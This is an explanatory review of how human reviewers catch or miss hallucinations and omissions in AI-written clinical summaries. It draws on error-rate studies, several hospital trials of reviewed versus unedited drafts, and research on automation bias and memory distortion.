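# Human review and feedback as a check on hallucination in AI-written summaries

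## What counts as a hallucinated summary, and where a person can check it

Automatic summarization software shortens a document while keeping its main points. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of this work. Hospitals use them to draft discharge summaries, and other organizations use them to summarize interviews, legal files, meetings and news reports. The drafts read well and are mostly right, but some statements in them have no basis in the original document. The usual safeguard is a human reviewer who compares the draft with its source and corrects it before anyone relies on it. Researchers have studied how well this works mainly in medicine, so their findings may not fully apply to courts or government offices.

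### The kinds of error

Suppose a clinic's record of a visit reads as follows:

> The patient, a 71-year-old woman, slipped on a wet kitchen floor on Tuesday evening and put out her left hand to break the fall. The left wrist is swollen and sore, but she can move all her fingers. An X-ray of the left wrist shows no fracture. She takes warfarin and is allergic to penicillin. She lives with her daughter, who drove her in. She should see her own doctor in two weeks.

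And suppose a model summarizes it like this:

> A 71-year-old woman fell at home on Tuesday. An X-ray of her right wrist showed no fracture. She takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting. The clinic gave her ibuprofen. She should see her own doctor in two weeks.

The right wrist is an *intrinsic error*, a statement that misreports or contradicts something in the source. The ibuprofen is an *extrinsic error*, a statement that adds something the source doesn't contain. Both are *hallucinations*, which are any statements in a summary that the source does not support. The missing penicillin allergy is an *omission*, something important in the source that the summary leaves out. Omissions can do as much harm as hallucinations, but they need a separate count because no sentence in the summary contains the error. The summary also leaves out the daughter, but that detail is unimportant, so a person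 checking for omissions has to judge what the summary should have kept.

Warfarin does slow clotting, but the record doesn't say so, and on a strict reading the clause is an extrinsic error just like the ibuprofen. A summary has *faithfulness* if it says only what its source supports, and *factuality* if it agrees with the world. It can have either one without the other. If a clerk mistyped the woman's age and she is really 73, then "71-year-old" is faithful but false. In an example from *FaithBench*, a collection of hard test cases (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), if a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odorless is a hallucination, even though water is odorless. *FaithBench* labels additions like the warfarin clause "benign" when general knowledge supports them and a reader would accept them.

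Human writers often add harmless information that isn't in the source. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of cancer research summaries, reports that an automated check found a hallucination rate of 40.6% in expert-written summaries for lay readers and 9.6% in a model's scientific summaries. The two sets came from different collections, so the comparison is rough, but the experts' rate was probably higher because they had added context to help their readers. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in science news. Human-written summaries scored below the average of five models when the check used only the source, but their scores recovered when it could draw on outside knowledge.

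Reviewers check a summary against its source because, for most records, there is nothing else to check it against. Anyone can look up what warfarin does, but the only place to check whether a clinic gave a particular patient ibuprofen is the patient's record.

### Why the errors do not show

Nothing in the invented summary looks wrong. "Right wrist" reads as naturally as "left wrist", and a clinic might well give ibuprofen for a sore joint. A language model writes by picking likely next words, and this process produces both supported and unsupported statements, so both have the same confident tone. A hallucination is a mismatch between the summary and its source, so a reader who has only the summary can't see it.

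Liu and colleagues also had crowd workers, people without field training who label text online for pay, rate human summaries alongside those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. On five-point scales, the human summaries led on informativeness and faithfulness by 0.17 to 0.51 points, while GPT and Claude led on coherence by 0.13 to 0.25. These ratings don't measure how often summaries contain errors, but they suggest that smooth prose is a poor guide to whether a summary is faithful.

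Errors can be hard to spot even with the source at hand. Most of the 11 annotators who worked with Bao and colleagues were specialists in detecting hallucinations. Because models reword so freely that searching for a phrase often fails to find the passage behind it, the team built a tool that highlights source sentences close in meaning to the text an annotator selects. Even so, agreement in the first round, before the annotators talked, was sometimes no better than chance, which Bao and colleagues take as a sign that experienced professionals can miss errors. The cases were deliberately difficult, but the annotators were also better prepared than most people who approve summaries at work.

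### How often current models make them

The measured rate of hallucination depends heavily on what one counts. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, counted individual facts. They had 28 models summarize 1,800 conversations, including medical consultations, meetings and customer service exchanges. They split the 50,400 summaries into about 1.1 million facts and had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judge whether the conversation supported each one. GPT-5 did best, with 3.6% of its facts unsupported, and the small open model GLM-Z1-9B did worst, with 9.0%. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were better at picking out important content but no more faithful. GPT-5 was level with the much older GPT-4o, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had more unsupported facts than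 the ordinary version (6.1% against 4.7%).

The summaries averaged about 22 facts each, so at a rate of 3.6%, a summary of average length would contain about 0.8 unsupported facts.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues (2025) had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from model-written clinical notes. According to the review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, and judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or management. If a share *p* of sentences is hallucinated and the errors fall independently, the chance that a note of *n* sentences contains at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1.47%, that is about one in four for a 20-sentence note. The chance is lower if the errors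 cluster in a few notes.

Other studies count whole summaries. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, runs a public ranking in which its own software marks each summary as hallucinated or not, across some 7,700 articles. When the current version launched, Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were above 10%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. That is below the 4.4% of Flash Lite's *facts* that Zhou and colleagues found unsupported, even though on any one set of summaries the share with at least one bad fact can't be smaller than the average share of bad facts. The two tests used different texts, instructions and checking software (Vectara told the models not to infer anything, while Zhou and colleagues simply asked for a summary), and these differences evidently matter as much as the choice of model. Small clinical samples are another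 source of uncertainty. In *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, a language model rewrote 60 heart-scan reports for patients and made one hallucination, a wrong inference that a patient needed a pacemaker. One in 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

A single verdict on a whole summary can also hide errors. *Averaging Bias* (2026) found summaries that people had labeled faithful but in which all five AI judges objected to at least one sentence. The AI judges can also be wrong, and reviewers often disagree about what to count. It is therefore unsurprising that a review of the medical literature, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, does not pool its studies into one figure.

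Models seem to add unsupported material to summaries more often than they contradict the source. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), emergency physicians checked 100 summaries by GPT-4. They found statements that were wrong or contradicted the record in 10% of the summaries, additions in 42% and omissions in 47%. The study uses the word "hallucination" only for the additions. Of the 48 additions listed, 15 were guesses at words removed from the notes for privacy reasons, which wouldn't happen with a live record. Another 11 were outpatient appointments that nobody had arranged. Most of the errors were minor, but one summary attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. *Faithful by Design* (2026) found a similar pattern in three models that summarized clinical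 trials. Its one annotator scored 51 pairs of outputs from 1 to 3, where 3 is fully faithful. Unsupported claims scored lowest, at 1.55, compared with 2.29 for factual accuracy.

All these studies tested models from 2025 or early 2026 at the latest, and newer ones may do better.

### The Mount Sinai study

The study closest to everyday hospital use is a preprint from Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, which Bodanki, Capone and colleagues posted on medRxiv in August 2026. The figures here come from Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), a news summary of the preprint. The researchers tested a commercial tool inside Epic's record system, using 706 summaries from 445 hospital encounters. They built an automatic checker to judge whether the source supports a summary's statements. The checker split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 small units of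 content and flagged 11.79% of the units, or about seven per summary.

The reliability of the figure of seven hallucinations per summary depends on the checker. In a validation set of five summaries, it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 units and disagreed on nine. If all nine were false alarms and the rest of the data looked the same, about a quarter of the flags would be wrong, which would still leave around five hallucinations per summary. Yesil Science describes the flagged units as "fabricated", but that claims more than was measured, since a flagged unit may be a garbled detail or a false alarm.

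On average, the tool drew on only 5.8% of each patient's notes. This is probably partly by design, as Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes its Inpatient Insights feature as an analysis of *recent* patient data, but it leaves a lot of room for omissions. The researchers also generated 385 summaries a second time, and only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning, so a physician who has checked one version can't assume the next will say the same thing. Of the clinicians surveyed, 45.9% felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification. That looks rather high given seven flags per summary, though Yesil Science reads it as skepticism.

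### Where a person can step in

The obvious time to check a summary is before it goes into the file or out to the patient, when a reviewer can read the draft against its source and correct it. Stanford Medicine tried a loose form of this in 2025. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports that 11 physicians on one unit received AI drafts of their patients' discharge summaries by email every morning and could use or ignore them. In their feedback on 100 drafts, the physicians mentioned some omissions and inaccuracies, but rarely hallucinations. One physician told Stanford Report (2026) that a summary had highlighted a patient's anemia, which she hadn't been fully aware of. That is good for the patient, but it also shows that a reviewer may not know everything in the source.

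A person can also give feedback that changes later drafts. The correction might go back to the model for another attempt, change the instructions used for every draft, or become training data. Liang, Colston and colleagues, in *An LLM Pipeline to Elevate the Clinician Voice*, used a language model to sort clinicians' free-text comments on a hospital chart-summary tool into countable strengths and weaknesses, so that developers could see what to fix.

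The last point at which a person can check is after use, by auditing a sample of summaries already in circulation. An audit comes too late for anyone who has acted on a bad summary, but it lets an organization learn its error rate. The Mount Sinai study worked much like an audit. Physicians checked a handful of summaries, and software extended the check to the rest.

A simple formula connects the three:

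residual errors = draft errors × (1 − detection rate) + errors the reviewer introduces

*Residual errors* are those still in the text after review, and the *detection rate* is the share of a draft's errors that the reviewer finds. Suppose a batch of drafts contains 100 errors, and the reviewer finds and fixes 80% of them but introduces 5 new ones through slips or mistaken corrections. Then 100 × (1 − 0.8) + 5 = 25 errors remain. If the detection rate drops to 50%, 55 remain.

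Review before use determines the detection rate and the number of errors introduced. Feedback lowers the number of draft errors, and an audit estimates how many errors are left. The formula needs counts of individual errors, so it can't use a figure like Vectara's 13.6%, which is a share of summaries. A summary with three errors is still a hallucinated summary after the reviewer fixes two of them. Omissions need a separate calculation. As models improve, the errors that reviewers introduce start to matter. With 10 draft errors instead of 100, and the same reviewer, 7 errors are left, 5 of which the reviewer introduced.

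People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about which part of it to work on. Some consider expert review necessary because only a person with training in the field and access to the source can tell what a draft got wrong, and because somebody has to answer for the result. Skeptics reply that sign-off protects less than it seems to, since a signature on an approved text is weak evidence of how many errors the reviewer found. Others think it wasteful to fix the same mistake in draft after draft, and want corrections to change the system itself so that fewer errors reach the reviewer. Still others want an automatic checker to go through every statement first, so that the reviewer can spend their time on the ones it flags.

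## The case for expert review of every draft

Many clinical researchers who test AI-written documents conclude that a clinician should read and correct each one before it reaches a patient or another doctor. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) call factual errors in such documents "clinically unacceptable" and want review to be "an essential step rather than an optional safeguard".

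One wrong word in a summary can harm a patient. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, which draws on 147 comments from 10 physicians, describes a summary that changed "moderate" to "severe" in describing a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. Doctors usually monitor a moderate narrowing but often replace the valve when it is severe, so a colleague who trusted the summary might refer the patient for an unnecessary operation.

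On this view, experts should check drafts because they have the training to notice mistakes. If a summary wrongly listed "severe aortic stenosis", a layperson would read past it, but a cardiologist might wonder why nobody had discussed surgery. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons made 150 comparisons and gave one of the two lowest scores for correctness 35 times, mostly because of dates after the operation that they took to be wrong. These scores don't show how many errors the surgeons missed.

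Takayama and colleagues also suggest that correcting a draft is easier than writing from nothing, because the clinician doesn't have to find, arrange and phrase the material and so has more attention left for judging whether it is right. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) offer some indirect support in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. Physicians in the study revised accounts of 100 hospital stays until each met a quality standard, changing 31.5% of the AI-written text and 44.8% of the text written by other physicians. However, the AI versions contained more made-up statements, and the amount of text a reviewer changes is a poor measure of how much reading the review required.

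The reading required is a difficulty for the argument that correcting a summary is easier than writing one. François Grolleau, who led the Stanford trial of AI discharge summaries, told Stanford Report that the information in medical systems is "too much for any human to process". If so, it is also too much for a reviewer. A reviewer can check a statement in the draft by looking up one passage, which is easier than writing the summary. But to find an omission, they have to read the whole record or already know the patient. The argument is therefore more convincing for hallucinations than for omissions.

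If the argument is right, a reviewed draft should be better than both an unedited draft and a document a person writes from scratch. Testing this requires comparing all three. According to Takayama and colleagues, most earlier studies judged only the model's output, and the two that timed physicians as they edited drafts didn't rate the finished documents.

### The Kyoto trial

Takayama and colleagues ran their pilot randomized trial in the eye department of Kyoto University Hospital in February and March 2025. They randomized 21 physicians, four of whom dropped out for lack of time before learning which group they were in. The remaining 17 each wrote a discharge summary and then a referral letter for six simulated patients, whose conditions ranged from cataract to optic neuritis.

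Eight of the physicians edited drafts from CocktailAI, a tool that uses a language model to pull details from the record into a template. The other nine filled in the same templates themselves. Both groups could copy and paste from the record. The researchers also kept the unedited drafts as a third set of documents. Five ophthalmologists then scored every document from 0 to 10 without knowing which group it came from.

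| Mean overall quality (95% confidence interval) | Discharge summaries | Referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Draft reviewed by a physician | 7.8 (7.4 to 8.2) | 8.0 (7.6 to 8.4) |
| Written by hand | 6.9 (6.3 to 7.6) | 6.8 (6.2 to 7.4) |
| Unedited draft | 6.0 (5.5 to 6.5) | 5.3 (4.9 to 5.8) |

The reviewed drafts ranked first for both kinds of document. Review raised the drafts' scores by 1.8 points for summaries and 2.7 for referrals. This increase is the trial's best evidence for review because it comes from comparing the same documents before and after editing.

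The advantage over writing by hand is smaller and less certain. The main analysis accounts for the tendency of the six documents by each physician to resemble each other. The estimated gain is 1.17 points for referrals (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.93) and 0.84 for summaries (−0.24 to 1.91), so the true difference for summaries could be zero. Both gains are statistically significant in a simpler analysis that treats every document as independent, but the main analysis is more reliable because each group had only eight or nine physicians.

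Review did not clearly save time. Writing a summary by hand took about seven and a half minutes, and writing a referral took just under three. Physicians who edited drafts were 59.4 seconds faster on summaries (from 150.6 seconds faster to 31.7 slower) and 52.9 seconds slower on referrals (from 7.0 seconds faster to 112.9 slower). Neither difference was statistically significant, and together they amount to a saving of about six seconds per patient. Takayama and colleagues think the rigid template suited summaries better than referrals, which vary more in style. The order of the tasks may also have mattered, since physicians who had just written a summary by hand had already worked out part of the referral, while those in the other group had a second draft to check.

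The trial has some other weaknesses:

- Only one ophthalmologist rated each case, so nobody knows whether a second would have agreed. This probably didn't favor any group, because the same person rated all three versions of a case, but it leaves the results dependent on the tastes of five people. Two of them had also written the simulated records.
- The blinding was imperfect. When the raters guessed where documents came from, they were right about 56% to 76% of the reviewed and handwritten ones, well above the third that chance would give.
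- The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was small even for early 2025, and the department had helped to develop the tool. The researchers also set the model to give the most predictable output, so the eight drafts of each document were probably almost identical. The low scores for unedited drafts may really rest on about six summaries and six referrals.
- Simulated records are tidier than real ones, with fewer gaps and contradictions for a model or a physician to trip over.

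A stronger model would probably have written better drafts and left the physicians less to improve.

### A better draft, and less to gain

A study at an emergency department in Seoul tested review with a stronger starting point. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 592 of the hospital's cases. Six emergency physicians then wrote discharge notes by hand for 50 other cases. After an hour's break, they edited the model's drafts for the same cases in a different order. Three other emergency physicians rated all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been produced.

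| Mean rating | Written by hand | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical utility | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited drafts beat the handwritten notes on all four measures, and the median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.0. Both results somewhat overstate the benefit of editing, because the physicians always wrote by hand first and so already knew the cases when they edited. But the edited drafts scored lower than the unedited ones on completeness and correctness and were no more useful, so review in this hospital did not clearly improve on the AI alone.

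The physicians seem to have removed good content. Completeness fell and conciseness rose by more, as one would expect if they were mainly cutting. Whether that matters depends on what they cut. In the example of the injured wrist, omitting the mention of the daughter would do almost no harm and omitting the penicillin allergy could be dangerous, but either omission could lower the completeness score.

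Some evidence suggests that the physicians and the raters had different ideas about what belonged in a note. Song and colleagues found six drafts that had left something out, but 21 of the 36 notes that physicians had handwritten for those cases left out the same item. They conclude that the missing details were mostly unimportant. The physicians may have been equally unconcerned about what they deleted. However, for patients who had seen a specialist, the raters found the unedited drafts more useful than the edited ones, so some of the cuts probably removed things that another doctor would want.

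Cutting is a less obvious explanation for the drop in correctness, since a shorter note isn't necessarily less accurate. The physicians may have deleted necessary qualifications or introduced mistakes of their own. The drop also may not be real, since it was only 0.07 points and the raters agreed with each other least on correctness. They also saw each unedited draft six times, once alongside each physician's notes, and may have come to recognize it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, edited and unedited drafts still differed only in conciseness. In the same check, the edited notes' lead over notes written by hand remained statistically significant only on clinical utility.

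The Kyoto and Seoul results are consistent if the benefit of review depends on how much is wrong with the draft. The Kyoto drafts scored 5.3 and 6.0 out of 10, so almost any competent edit would improve them. The Seoul drafts scored 4.45 out of 5 for correctness, so an editor's own mistakes and deletions can cancel out the corrections.

### When drafts beat doctors

A much larger study from Imperial College London tested AI summaries that no one had edited. Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues published it in November 2026 as *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries*. They used 1,294 real stays in a group of five London hospitals. For 645 of the stays, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote a new summary from the record, and for the other 649 the researchers used the clinician's original summary. Twelve doctors who regularly write discharge summaries judged the summaries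 without knowing who or what had written each one. They would have signed 92% of the AI summaries with at most minor changes, but only 70% of the clinicians' summaries.

The AI summaries also looked safer. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* that 26.2% of the AI summaries scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries. For the section on follow-up plans, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%.

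The physicians' working conditions may explain much of the difference from Kyoto, where the unedited drafts scored below the handwritten documents. The Kyoto physicians worked from short, tidy records and knew they were in a study, while the London summaries came from ordinary shifts, when doctors are busy and forget things. But AI summaries don't always do better under real working conditions. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries, and both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%.

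Imperial College London concludes that doctors should review AI summaries, because some of those in its study contained incorrect information. The study compared AI drafts with doctors' summaries, so it can't show what review adds. It could even be used to argue for dropping review, if the realistic alternative is a summary by a tired doctor. But the harm scores support review more strongly than the 92% approval rate suggests. Only 8% of the AI summaries weren't approved, but 26.2% scored 3 or higher for potential harm, so the doctors must have approved at least 18% of all the AI summaries despite such a score. Presumably they expected the "minor changes" to fix the problem.

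It would help to know how many of the 92% needed changes. In an earlier development study by the same group, *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) asked doctors whether they would sign their names to nine summaries by GPT-4. The doctors would have signed three unchanged and five with minor changes, and they rejected one. Nine cases are far too few for a reliable rate, but most of the approvals depended on someone editing the text.

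### Review on a working ward

The physicians in the Stanford pilot were discharging real patients, unlike the raters in London and the physicians in Kyoto and Seoul. Grolleau and colleagues, who published the pilot in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026, followed 384 discharges from one unit between August and October 2025. Each night their tool, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a draft, refined it and checked it for hallucinations. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), it also linked every statement to the note it came from. These links make a statement quick to verify but don't help reviewers find what the draft has left out.

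Physicians used AI text in 57% of the discharges. They gave detailed feedback on 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged that, if left unedited, 88 of the drafts had no potential for harm and one was likely to cause moderate harm. These results may be a little optimistic, because only 12 of the 100 drafts came from the 165 cases in which physicians hadn't used the AI's text, so the worst drafts could easily be missing from the figures.

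The omissions are a good argument for having the patient's own doctor do the review. Some of the missing events happened after the tool had written its overnight draft, and some of the missing laboratory results were stored outside the notes it could read. A doctor who had seen the patient that morning could catch these omissions, while even a perfect comparison of the draft with those notes would miss them.

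The physicians' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4, which fits the claim that correcting is easier than writing, although the time they saved was small and not statistically significant. The study had no comparison group, so other changes on the unit could have contributed. The pilot shows that doctors will review drafts on a working ward and that the drafts are mostly harmless. However, nobody rated the summaries after the physicians edited them, so it is unclear how much the edits improved them.

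### Counting the hallucinations

Most of this evidence consists of quality ratings, and a rating can go up because a reviewer added a missing detail or fixed the style. The Kyoto raters did score hallucinations separately, and unedited drafts came last on most of the separate scores. But Takayama and colleagues don't report how many hallucinations the physicians removed or left in.

Average ratings can also miss the errors that matter most. Suppose one draft in 50 contains a serious hallucination, and a reviewer's correction raises that draft's score from 1 to 5. The average for all 50 rises by only 0.08. In Seoul, editing lowered the average correctness score by 0.07, so trivial losses across many notes could hide a correction that prevented real harm. If drafts keep improving, the case for review will increasingly depend on rare errors like this, and average quality will be the wrong measure.

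The Stanford physicians counted only the hallucinations they noticed, which appeared in two of 100 drafts. If they noticed half, the true figure would be four. Even if they noticed all of them, a sample of 100 is compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. Williams and colleagues had physicians search 100 of GPT-4's emergency summaries specifically for errors, and 42 contained hallucinations. Stanford's newer model and its built-in check probably explain much of that gap, but some of it may be due to how hard the physicians were looking.

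Of the four main studies, only the one in Seoul followed a hallucination through review. Song and colleagues checked all 50 drafts for made-up content and found it in one, which recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the least experienced left the splint in. The result is encouraging, but one error is not enough to estimate a detection rate, and conditions were unusually favorable because all six had written their own note on the same patient earlier in the experiment.

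## The case that sign-off misses errors

Skeptics accept that reviewers catch some errors, but they argue that a signature doesn't show how many, and that reviewers will probably catch a smaller share as drafts improve. If so, a hospital that treats every signed summary as verified has less protection than it assumes. Summaries in the Kyoto trial received higher quality ratings after physicians reviewed them, but those ratings don't show how many hallucinations the physicians missed.

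### Why reviewers overlook mistakes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook its mistakes. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have documented it in many kinds of software that advises clinicians, and that it varies with the difficulty of the task, the user's experience and the workload. It can lead people to act on false information or fail to act when they should. In the injured-wrist example, a doctor might leave the ibuprofen in, or forget to add the penicillin allergy because the draft looks finished.

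People also pay less attention when there is little to find. Psychologists have found that people who search X-ray images of luggage for weapons miss a larger share of them when they are rare, and that attention fades during long, monotonous monitoring tasks. It is unclear whether these effects are as large for people who read summaries, but a doctor who has just read 40 clean drafts also has good reason to expect the next one to be clean.

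That expectation depends on the errors the doctor notices, which may be far fewer than the errors in the drafts. Suppose one draft in ten contains an error and the doctor notices half of them. The error rate then appears to the doctor to be one in 20. If the doctor reads less carefully as a result, they will notice fewer errors, and the apparent rate will soon fall further.

A polished draft makes both problems worse. Typos and half-finished sentences in a tired colleague's note often show where to look for mistakes. A model's smooth prose lacks those clues and gives an impression of competence. William Small, the physician who led NYU Langone's test of AI summaries, warns in the Becker's Hospital Review article *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* that these tools can convince clinicians that what they are reading is correct. He adds that people who are multitasking are especially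 prone to automation bias because copying and pasting is so easy.

Documents can improve even when reviewers become less attentive. Suppose reviewers introduce no errors of their own, and the drafts in a batch improve from 100 errors to 10 while the detection rate drops from 80% to 40%. Residual errors still fall, from 20 to 6. But if the drafts improve only to 70 errors and the detection rate drops to 60%, residual errors rise from 20 to 28. Small improvements in the drafts are therefore riskier than large ones, at least if they make reviewers relax.

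### A trial that counted what doctors missed

The most direct evidence comes from a trial in a pediatric emergency department, where researchers compared AI drafts with the versions clinicians signed. They posted the trial on medRxiv in October 2026. The figures here come from *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a news summary of the preprint.

The researchers randomized 153 children about to go home from the hospital. For one group, clinicians assembled the discharge documents from standard templates. For the other, an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, which a clinician reviewed. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with AI-assisted ones, so nearly a quarter were missing. The main outcome, whether the families' understanding matched the record at follow-up, was almost identical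 in the two groups (difference −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10).

The comparison of drafts with signed versions produced a more interesting result:

| Error in the AI draft | In the drafts | Corrected | Left in | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 16 | 27% |
| Both kinds | 44 | 24 | 20 | 55% |

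The residual-error formula gives 44 × (1 − 24/44) = 20 remaining errors, plus any the clinicians introduced, which the figures don't include. Review cut these two kinds of error from about three for every four documents to about one for every three.

The clinicians' overall detection rate of 55% depends on the mix of errors in the drafts. If another model misread just as many abbreviations but invented nothing, the same clinicians, reading in the same way, would catch only about 27% of its errors. Misread abbreviations made up half of the errors in the drafts and 80% of those that remained after review.

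With only 22 errors of each kind, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 95% for additions and from 11% to 50% for abbreviations. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is probably real. However, the calculation treats every error as independent, and a few hurried clinicians or one repeatedly misread abbreviation could account for many of the misses.

A plausible reason for such a difference is that unsupported additions are easier to notice than wrong expansions. An unsupported addition is an extrinsic error, and a clinician who has just treated the child may well notice a test or treatment that never happened. Similarly, in Song and colleagues' study in Seoul, five of six physicians deleted the invented splint. A wrong expansion is an intrinsic error and is usually a genuine medical term. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine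 sulfate. Someone reading the draft sees a real condition or drug in a sensible place, and may discover the mistake only by checking the original shorthand.

Yesil concludes that doctors skim past these expansions. That is likely, but we can't tell from the counts whether a clinician missed an error or saw it and left it alone. A busy doctor might not bother to fix a clumsy expansion if any colleague would know what it meant. If that happened often, the clinicians noticed more than 27% of the wrong expansions.

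### Why edits are a poor measure of safety

Clinicians in the pediatric trial edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts (83%) but left 20 errors in. They made 24 corrections to the two kinds of error, which can have involved at most 24 drafts. In at least half of the drafts they edited, they changed only other things, such as the style or a missing detail. A hospital that tracked only the share of drafts edited might therefore overestimate how carefully its staff were reviewing them.

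The number of edits depends on both the quality of the draft and the diligence of the reviewer, so an edit count alone can't separate the two. A doctor may leave a draft unchanged because it was perfect or because they didn't read it, and may edit one heavily to fix a dangerous mistake or just because they dislike the model's prose.

Measuring the amount of text changed doesn't solve the problem. In their study at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, Small and colleagues counted the fewest characters an editor would have to add, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final version. By that measure, changing "right wrist" to "left wrist" counts as four edits, while rewriting one wordy but accurate sentence could easily count as 50.

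The NYU Langone results show that a low edit count can be misleading. The researchers took 100 general medicine stays from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. Each stay had two summaries, one written by a physician at the time and one generated by a tool in Epic's record system that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents (doctors in training) spent ten minutes reading a patient's record and then had three minutes to improve each summary, without being told whether a physician or the tool had written it. Eight attending (fully qualified) physicians then compared the edited versions.

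The residents had changed a smaller share of the AI text, and their edits altered its meaning less. Yet when the attending physicians judged which version had less made-up or erroneous content, they chose the physician's in 52 of 200 comparisons and the AI's in 19, and saw no difference in the other 129. In 43 of the 52, they rated the physician's version only slightly better. They attributed many of the AI's errors to awkward language and events in the wrong order.

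Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead doctors who are short of time to make more documentation errors than they do now. It isn't clear evidence of automation bias, though, because nobody rated the accounts before the residents edited them. Suppose the AI drafts contained 20 errors and the physicians' accounts 10. Residents who caught half the errors in each would leave 10 in the AI drafts and 5 in the physicians' accounts, even without automation bias.

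The blinding also means the residents probably weren't simply deferring to a machine, unless they could recognize the AI's style. They could still have trusted the AI accounts because the writing was good. The tool's age may also have contributed. GPT-4 could take in only a limited amount of text at the time, so the tool worked from summaries of summaries, which often scrambled the order of events. Newer models don't need that workaround, and the hospital has since added links from each statement to its source note.

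### How much gets read at all

The residents in New York and the physicians in Seoul were taking part in studies and were expected to read the drafts. In ordinary work, some drafts get less attention. Stoiacovici and colleagues surveyed staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2026. Of the 126 physicians, nurses and public health specialists in the analysis, 56 used AI for clinical documents at least once a week, mostly through ChatGPT. They reported checking an average of 70.3% of the outputs line by line before putting them in the record.

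The 70.3% figure refers to whole outputs, so about three drafts in ten didn't get a line-by-line check, which limits what even a very good reviewer can achieve. If people catch 80% of the errors in the drafts they check and none in the others, the overall detection rate is 0.703 × 0.8, or about 56%. The true rate would be a little higher if they skim the rest. On the other hand, people tend to overstate how careful they are, and fewer than half of those invited returned the questionnaire. The hospital's staff were mostly using a general chatbot, so habits may differ where a hospital has built the tool into its record system.

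Of the 56 regular users, 36 had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety. About three quarters said they were concerned about factual errors, so ignorance of the risk is not the obvious explanation.

Users who trusted AI more tended to check a smaller proportion of its output (a correlation of −0.31). Trust may make people careless, but checking less may also preserve trust, because people who rarely check will rarely find mistakes. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true. If they are, reviewers who check the least will also be the slowest to learn that they should check more.

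### Reviewing from memory

A doctor who treated the patient may check the draft against memory rather than against the record. This helps when the doctor remembers things that nobody wrote down, but reading the draft can change what the doctor remembers.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested this with two short animated videos of a car hitting a pedestrian at an intersection. The videos differed mainly in the road sign, which was a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other. Each participant watched one video. A day or two later, they read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one, then took a test with two answer choices per question.

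The analysis included 328 people. Those who had read an accurate summary chose the right sign 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who had read a misleading one. Nearly all participants (96.6%) correctly recalled whether the scene took place by day or at night, so they hadn't forgotten the video altogether. The misleading summaries misled people as much when the researchers attributed them to an AI as when they attributed them to a person. People who knew AI well, or distrusted it, did no better. A "written by AI" label is therefore unlikely to protect a reviewer who works from memory.

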